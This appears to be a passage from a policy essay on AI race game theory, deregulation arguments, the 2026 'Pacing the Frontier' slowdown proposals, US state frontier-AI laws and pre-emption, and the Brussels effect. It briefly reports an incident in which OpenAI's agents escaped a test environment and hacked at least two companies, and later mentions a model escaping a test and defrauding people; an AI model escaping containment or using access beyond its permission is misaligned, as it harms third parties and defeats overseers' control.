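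A close race can be more or less dangerous than one with a clear leader, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard has almost no chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a capable laggard that dreads losing will gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, the risk falls, because it can then compete just as well with a version it understands better.

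Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if the chance that this causes a disaster is below about 17%. Just above 17%, the laggard can be content to hold back. Research that lowered the risk from just above that level to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous versions.

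Stafford and colleagues report the safest stable outcome in each situation. The difference between the safest and most dangerous stable outcomes is largest when each side will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game. In those situations, a credible exchange of information might achieve a lot without any threat of punishment.

All of these models may be wrong about important facts. They assume a race with a large prize for finishing first, whereas an advantage in AI may be temporary. They treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, although several American companies compete with each other as well as with China. They leave out governments that would prefer a disaster for everyone to a rival's victory. In Stafford and colleagues' model, each side knows exactly how advanced the other is, and progress comes at a fixed average rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume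 that the two states agree on how decisive the race is. The models contain no agreements, so they show what may happen without a deal but not whether a deal would fail. Their percentages come from values of enmity and capability that the modellers chose rather than measured for the United States and China.

### The race as an argument against rules

Politicians and companies also cite the race as a reason to remove rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". By this reasoning, a country should give up safety oversight because moving faster will bring it a lead worth more than the lost safety. Abiri gives many American examples. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump rescinded his predecessor's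 executive order on AI in 2025, on the grounds that its requirements threatened American technological leadership. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

There is less evidence from China, as Abiri acknowledges, because outsiders can't see how the government makes its decisions. The government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI, and Reuters judged that version far less onerous than the draft. But it still required security assessments, algorithm registration and respect for "core socialist values".

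Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to get ahead of another country makes sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation slows companies a great deal, and if the faster country ends up more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by deregulating soon disappears. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. And a country without safeguards makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons in the near future, and later risks deploying systems it cannot control.

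If Abiri is right about security, a country would be better off with safeguards whatever its rival did, so neither game describes the real choice. The country would not need a treaty to adopt safeguards either. So although he warns of collective vulnerability, his argument supports national law at least as strongly as it supports global rules.

Parts of Abiri's argument are open to doubt. He notes that much of the research on whether regulation hurts innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker can meet an emissions standard and still release a new model that year, but a rule that makes a laboratory wait three months is intended to slow it down. The rapid spread of AI capabilities also weakens his case a little. If Chinese developers catch up within months, American safeguards against misuse keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only for those months, though they would still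 reduce the risk of an accident in an American laboratory.

It also matters whether the race causes deregulation or is only an excuse for it. Abiri thinks the idea of a race survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If that is the main reason, an agreement with China would remove one of their arguments for deregulation without changing their motive for it.

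### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes intense pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone.

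Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which fits an assurance game better. A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. So at least one leading company stopped without waiting for its rivals, though only after something had gone wrong.

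In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for slower progress now. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for the others.

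Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal, but the two governments did not. The writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In terms of the first table, he put a high value on racing alone.

Beijing dismissed Amodei's AI slowdown plan as a Cold War script. It had a specific reason for suspicion, because the essay proposing the plan also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance.

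China's position is easier to understand if the payoffs in the game are unequal. Suppose mutual care is worth 3 to the leader but only 1.5 to the laggard, because it keeps the laggard in second place. If racing alone is worth 2, the leader prefers mutual care and the laggard prefers to race. Reassurance won't change the laggard's choice. The laggard would need a larger share of the benefits, such as access to technology, or stronger evidence that racing is dangerous.

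A government that refuses to slow down can still take care to avoid some kinds of accident. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and general controls on the pace of development. The limits might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one. He still opposed a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Some critics thought the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar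 called for a ban on AI that humans cannot control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

Others suspected a commercial motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. But a compulsory wait after each advance would mostly burden the leading companies and give those behind them time to catch up. Sacks and the Chinese government both distrust the plan because they see a leader trying to set terms that favour itself, though a self-interested proposal may still reduce the risk.

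Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This would be unexpected in a race to the bottom. Its share price rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. But the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares on the same day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

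The same blog raises the more important problem that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see when training begins. A delay that rivals can't check gives them little reason to delay as well. Embedded evaluators could confirm the delay to other American companies, but Chinese officials would have less reason to believe them.

Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its competitors, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If Anthropic's standard of safety is too low, he argues, the gain in safety does not outweigh the harm from the faster race.

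### Can a leader afford to be careful alone?

A country that is far enough ahead might not need its rival's agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

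Amodei made the same case in an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025. He wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of that lead to work on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. Anthropic also argues, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies have to stay ahead to shape the rules for AI.

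In his November essay, Amodei estimated that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, at most half the two-year lead he had wanted. The estimate comes from an executive whose company has an interest in the policy debate.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is narrowing. Abiri's figures, which fall from 9% to 2%, measure the gap in test performance, while Amodei's estimate measures it in months, and one can shrink while the other doesn't. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole field has sped up by that much, a nine-month lead now represents as much progress as an 18-month lead did then, so a gap that stayed the same in months would have grown in capability.

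No American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down on its own. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic waited nine months because it could do so and stay ahead of Chinese competitors, it would fall behind OpenAI long before then. Congress could solve this part of the problem without a treaty by making every American developer wait. This is a strong argument for national law, because much of the pressure to take less care comes from competitors in the same country.

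But the waits add up. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, two waits of 90 days would eliminate a six-month lead and four would eliminate a 12-month lead. The loss might be smaller in practice because followers learn from leaders, for example by training their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. If American companies released new models more slowly, the developers who imitate them might slow down too.

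A country can also lose its lead through theft. If a rival can copy a model's weights, a country that spends months testing the model carefully may end up level with that rival. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

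Even a secure lead does not make the lagging country careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard is dangerous when it still has a realistic chance of winning, as a country six to 12 months behind may well have. If it also dreads losing, it may take risks that it would avoid if it were level, and the leader may deploy sooner to finish first. Keeping China slightly behind could then be worse than either letting it catch up or leaving it so far behind that it stopped competing. If the two countries were less hostile, a modest American lead would be the safer situation. Much therefore depends on how badly each government thinks it would fare if the other won.

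As the US lead over China narrows, the United States risks more by taking precautions alone and gains more from an agreement. China may also find a joint slowdown easier to accept if it no longer means staying in second place. With a long lead, the United States can offer more but has less need of a deal.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would keep to it voluntarily, but when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The American proposals of 2026 offer China little of this kind. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while restricting its access to chips, and the pact would require the United States to give something up as well.

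## Does competition between rule-makers weaken rules or improve them?

Countries that race to build AI also compete to host AI companies, as do regions within a country. A government that wants data centres, tax revenue and engineers may relax its rules to get them. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether regulatory competition harms the public. If it improves rules, a single global rule would remove that benefit, but if it weakens them, national AI laws may be too lax even where every parliament means well.

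### Moving house and moving a charter

The theory that competition improves rules began with local government. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout imagined people choosing among towns as shoppers choose among shops. A family that wants good schools and accepts high taxes moves to one town, while a retired couple who want low taxes move to another. Towns that waste money lose residents. People reveal what they want by moving, so nobody has to ask them.

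Tiebout set seven conditions under which towns resemble small firms in a competitive market, as *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba, 2007) puts it. People must be able to move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and not be tied to one place by their jobs. A town's services must neither help nor harm people elsewhere. The other two conditions concern the best size for a town. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, worked out a rigorous version of the theory and found that, even in its own field, it needed very special assumptions. When he relaxed them, there was sometimes no stable outcome, or only an inefficient one.

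The best-known dispute about regulatory competition concerns company charters. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs disputes between its managers and its shareholders. Delaware has attracted far more companies than its size would suggest, and it earns a good part of its revenue from their fees. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that this income had led Delaware to favour managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders. He wanted Congress to stop the "race for the bottom" with federal standards.

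Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if the law let its managers exploit them. The company would then find it harder to raise money and would be a cheaper target for a takeover, after which the managers might lose their jobs. So managers had good reason to incorporate in a state whose law protected shareholders.

The evidence is inconclusive. Robert Daines (2001) studied American public companies from 1981 to 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would expect. But Guhan Subramanian (2004) found no such advantage for large companies in any year from 1991 to 2002, and none for small ones after 1996. There may also be less competition than either side assumed. Around the time of these studies, about half of public companies were incorporated outside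 Delaware, mostly in the state where they had their headquarters, and no state other than Delaware was trying hard to attract incorporations.

Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument doesn't apply to the worst risks of AI. Shareholders can protect themselves from weak rules by paying less for the shares, but someone who catches an engineered disease had no chance to negotiate compensation for the risk.

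### When the harm leaves the state

Suppose a state gains 10 a year in taxes and wages from hosting an AI developer, and a safety rule would prevent expected harm of 30 a year. If the state adopts the rule, the developer will move to a neighbouring state without one. If all the harm falls where the developer is, the first state loses 10 and avoids 30, so it should adopt the rule and let the developer go. The neighbour will take the developer only if it minds the harm less, so competition works well in this case.

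Now suppose the harm is spread evenly over 15 states, so that each bears 2 wherever the developer is. A state that adopts the rule loses 10 and still bears 2, because the developer continues in another state. So no state adopts the rule, even though they would avoid a total harm of 30 if all of them did. This is why Tiebout's condition about effects on other towns matters more for AI than his other conditions.

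Another argument for competition is that nobody yet knows the right rule. If one state requires audits and another requires only published safety plans, legislators elsewhere can see which works better. Justice Louis Brandeis made this case in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". This argument, too, depends on the effects staying inside the state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who worries more about strict rules than lax ones, told the magazine Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He was referring to rules that force companies to redesign products for the whole country, but lax rules can also have effects outside the state.

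States also learn little about rare disasters from experimenting with different rules. Suppose strict rules cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90% under the lax rules and 95% under the strict ones. Most likely there would be no catastrophe under either, so nobody could tell from the record which rules were better. States can still learn what an audit costs, whether companies report incidents on time and which definitions cause confusion.

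### Factories and car exhausts

Economists have looked for "pollution havens", places that attract dirty industry with weak environmental rules. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) found that, among 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, those whose pollution-control costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, the effect equalled about 10% of the growth in trade. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter rules, lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries from 1972 to 1987 relative to counties that met the standards. Some of those jobs moved to the cleaner counties.

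Strict rules drive some activity away, but much less than all of it. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that the effect is larger for industries that can move easily. The pessimistic theory also requires governments to weaken their rules in response, and none of this evidence shows that they did.

Sometimes stricter rules spread instead. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country and later let other states adopt them. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to match California's. Car makers had designed cleaner cars to keep selling in California, so they had less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere. A wider rule would even help them against competitors who had not yet paid for the redesign.

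The two cases differ largely in what the rules applied to. A company can escape a limit on its factory's emissions by moving the factory to Mexico, but California's emissions limits for cars apply to cars sold in the state, wherever they are made.

### Where a model is built and where it is sold

The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a rule costs a developer 50 million dollars a year, moving its training to another state would cost 20 million a year, and it earns 300 million a year in profit from customers in the state with the rule. If the rule covers only models trained in the state, the developer moves and saves 30 million. If the rule covers every model sold there, moving would cost 20 million and save nothing. The developer could avoid the rule only by no longer selling in the state, which would lose it 300 million in profit to save 50 million. A state where the developer earned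 only 10 million would have much less power, because it would do better to leave that market.

California's legislators had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures for very large models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever the company had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out models by their size rather than by how dangerous their use was. The veto is therefore only weak evidence that threats to leave the state are effective.

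Companies have also threatened to withhold products, and sometimes done so. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. That spring, OpenAI blocked users in Italy after an order from the country's privacy regulator, then restored access about a month later with changes. In 2024, Meta withheld new image-handling models from users in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. Withholding a product puts pressure on a government by depriving local customers of it, but the developer is still bound by the rule if it wants those customers later.

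The clearest case of training moving because of a law is Chinese developers renting chips abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this loophole in American export controls. The US government could regulate the work in another country through its November licensing rule because the suppliers still needed American chips. This differs from a developer choosing the state with the weakest safety law, since the export controls were meant to deny Chinese companies the chips altogether.

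Rules on sales still leave a gap when harm occurs before a model's release, as in the Australian breach. A government can require evidence about testing as a condition of sale, but a company that sells nothing in its territory can ignore the requirement. The place where a model is built therefore still matters for this kind of harm.

### What American states have done

American states offer the best test so far, because several have passed laws on frontier AI and companies can move freely within their shared market. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic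 risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped to make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

SB 53 partly fills the gap in rules on sales by requiring large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the law doesn't specify its territorial scope, and Californian courts generally presume that state law stops at the border, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state. Texas's AI law covers both systems built there and products that Texans use, according to National Law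 Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A developer that leaves Texas but keeps its customers there is therefore still covered.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The table follows Cooley's comparison.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, December 2025 | New York, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
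| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force from | January 2026 | Replaced | January 2027 |

New York dropped its two most demanding requirements before they took effect and cut its penalties by 90%. Most of the changes copied California's law, and nothing in Cooley's account suggests that New York was trying to lure companies away, as in a race to the bottom. The amended act is also stricter than California's in some ways. Besides the shorter deadline, large developers must file ownership details and pay a fee, and a new state office can write further rules.

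In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modelled on the Californian and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It does, however, include the yearly independent audits that New York had dropped about three months earlier. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, calls these audits a new standard for oversight. In September, California passed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and require them to register, but don't oblige any developer to hire one (Mondaq, 2026, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Newsom then issued an order to consider placing independent inspectors inside frontier companies.

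CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans in these laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. That is closer to Vogel's account than to Cary's, but it is a weak test because complying with the laws costs companies little. Large developers already published safety plans before SB 53, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company it covers. Few companies would move a laboratory to avoid such a law. They would have a much stronger reason to move if a law made them delay a model by three months, but no state has one.

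Where state rules did weaken or fail, the pressure came largely from Washington and from lawsuits. In Utah, a Republican bill similar to SB 53 passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems with a narrower one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the original in court. Governor Jared Polis had worried from the start that the original law would hamper innovation in the state, so concern about losing business may have played a part too.

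### The fight over one federal rule

The White House and much of the industry want the federal government to override state AI laws, a power known as pre-emption. Congress has refused so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. That December, he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and states that regulate beyond their own borders. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also called for a bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions including laws on child safety and on the states'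 own use of AI.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the courts have not yet helped the administration much. Colorado rewrote its law before any judge had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI has also challenged a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend that law, and in November three appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's case (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November. Neither case concerns SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

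One ground for such suits is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate trade too heavily even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. In its suit, xAI complained that Colorado's law applied to any system that affected a single resident, wherever the company had built it (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Companies can move to escape a law that covers only what they build in the state, but a court may find that a law covering everything that reaches the state's residents goes too far.

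In Congress, the leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that instead proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, according to a report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trump could also veto the resulting bill.

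A federal ceiling would give companies one set of rules but stop states from trying anything stricter. A federal floor would prevent a race to the bottom and let states keep experimenting above it, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. In December, the Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

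The cost of the patchwork is uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025 alone, so it is weak evidence of what the three laws on frontier models cost. The overlap between those laws makes compliance easier. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, though it has to file twice.

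The argument for a single rule is stronger when laws would change the model itself. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that farmers can build separate pig pens to satisfy Californian buyers, but training a second frontier model for California would cost around a billion dollars. A state that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model for everyone else. If two states made contradictory demands, the developer might not be able to satisfy both. The transparency laws don't raise this problem, because a company can publish a safety plan without retraining anything.

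### From Washington to the world

Much of this could support one global rule if "state" were replaced with "country". A developer with customers in fifty countries also faces a patchwork of rules. The essay on the Yale blog mentions that a state's demands may affect billions of people around the world, not only other Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). A Kenyan or Brazilian official could make the same complaint about Washington.

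People on both sides of the American dispute divide the work similarly. In November, the country's governors asked Congress to let Washington handle risks of national and international scope and leave states to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies, wants Congress to govern the national market and states to police harmful uses (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). If the federal government should handle a risk because it crosses state lines, the same reasoning seems to support international governance of risks that cross national borders.

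The usual answer is that Washington can enforce its rules. Congress can bind California even if the state's whole legislature objects. Federal courts can strike down a state law, the Justice Department can sue, and agencies can withhold money. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it in turn cancels any local rules made since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A global rule, by contrast, would bind the United States and China only if they consented, and a government that expects to gain from lax rules at home can refuse.

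Californians also help elect the Congress that may overrule them, whereas no electorate chooses a world legislature. But a legislature that can impose a common rule can also forbid a better one. Congress, for example, could stop Illinois from requiring audits even if Illinois objected. A treaty normally leaves its members free to adopt stricter rules unless they agree to give up that freedom, as governments sometimes do in trade agreements.

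## How much can one country achieve with its own laws?

The US Congress can bind every AI developer in the country without asking another government. If a company breaks a national law, a regulator can demand its documents, a court can order it to stop, and the state can collect a fine. Most treaties rely on each member country to punish its own companies, so an international rule on AI would usually still need national laws to enforce it.

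National lawmakers also answer to voters much more directly than officials at international agencies do. For example, Representative Trahan's proposal to let stricter state AI laws remain in force came about two weeks after the midterm elections.

Governments can act quickly under their own laws and change course if they were wrong. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Amending a treaty often takes years, because its members have to agree to the change and then ratify it. That is a serious drawback for AI, where a definition of "advanced" soon goes out of date.

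The industry's concentration strengthens the argument for national regulation, but mainly for American and Chinese law. Kenya and Canada have parliaments accountable to voters and courts that can enforce their laws, but they have few or no frontier developers to regulate.

### Starting at home

Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the United States should focus first on domestic governance. Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, accepted that AI might one day become capable enough to require a global system of oversight. But he saw no path to one while the United States and China were in conflict over so many other issues. He also thought each country had a right to decide how to use AI, as long as it didn't cause catastrophic harm, and doubted that anyone could enforce even that limit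 without worldwide surveillance.

He did not oppose diplomacy, but argued mostly that domestic work should come first. He expected brief opportunities for international cooperation, and thought the United States would be more likely to seize them if it already had working practices that other countries could copy. His argument depends on the domestic work getting done, and twenty months later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

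Ball proposed that a public commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. He opposed a single government regulator because he feared that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups with something to lose would lobby it to slow AI down. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, when a customer misused their models. They would lose that protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

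Private regulators that compete for customers have an incentive to be lenient. Ball would counter this by making every developer a body has certified lose its protection if the commission revokes that body's licence for negligence, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the frontier companies, much as it hesitates to let a large bank fail, because doing so would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

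Ball thinks private bodies would also make international cooperation easier, because they work across borders more readily than governments do. Accounting firms already audit companies in many countries. But the reward for joining his system is protection in American courts, and a French court would have no duty to honour it unless France passed a similar law. A Chinese developer with few American customers would have little to fear from American lawsuits and so little reason to join.

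The bargain also does not cover accidents. Ball would keep a company liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people, so a developer could not use a certificate to avoid paying for a breach like the one in Australia. The audits might prevent some such breaches, but a foreign victim would still have to sue after the harm.

### How a law reaches beyond the border

A country's law can reach foreign companies through its market or through an essential input that they buy from it, such as advanced chips.

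Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the market route the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after noticing how often companies around the world followed European rules on chemicals, privacy and food. She set out five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the expertise and the power to punish violations. They must also prefer strict rules, since companies that meet a strict standard usually satisfy looser ones. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Finally, following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for companies than making different versions.

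The last condition explains why a company would obey a European rule outside Europe. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year worldwide, including 20 in a market with a strict rule that costs 5 to follow. It won't leave, since it would lose 20 to save 5. It could make a separate version for that market, which costs another 4, or sell the strict version everywhere, which avoids that cost but might put off some customers elsewhere.

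| The firm's choice | Profit if the strict version loses 2 in sales elsewhere | Profit if it loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the strict market | 80 | 80 |
| Make two versions | 91 | 91 |
| Sell the strict version everywhere | 93 | 85 |

The firm sells the strict version worldwide if doing so loses it only 2 in other markets. If the loss is 10, it sells that version only where the law requires it, so the rule protects only the people who live under it. In either case, a country whose market is worth 3 gets nothing, because the firm keeps 97 if it leaves and at most 95 if it stays.

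Small markets have more leverage over the firm if they adopt the same rule. If ten countries worth 3 each do so, the firm can comply in all ten for 5 and would lose 30 by leaving. If they write ten different rules that cost 5 each, the firm would have to pay 50 to keep 30, so it leaves them all. Small countries therefore have a strong reason to copy each other's laws, with or without a treaty.

How much it costs a company to make a separate version of an AI product for one country depends on what the rule covers. As with American state laws, a rule that changes how a developer trains or tests a model is likely to affect customers everywhere. But a company can cheaply switch off a feature or filter certain answers in one country, so a European ban on a particular use may do little for people in Brazil.

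Britain has roughly 3% of the world's economic output, so it has less of this kind of power. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) nevertheless hoped for a "London effect", in which a well-designed British law became a model for others. They suggested that the law cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Under their proposal, British regulators would rely on foreign regulators they could trust and step in directly only in emergencies. They acknowledged that no state could build such a system of mutual assurances alone. Britain has still not passed such a law. Its influence comes more from its AI Security Institute, whose tests are useful to developers.

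### The EU AI Act as a test

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast in 2022 that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would have a Brussels effect. They expected large American technology companies to follow some of the rules outside Europe, especially those for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the law.

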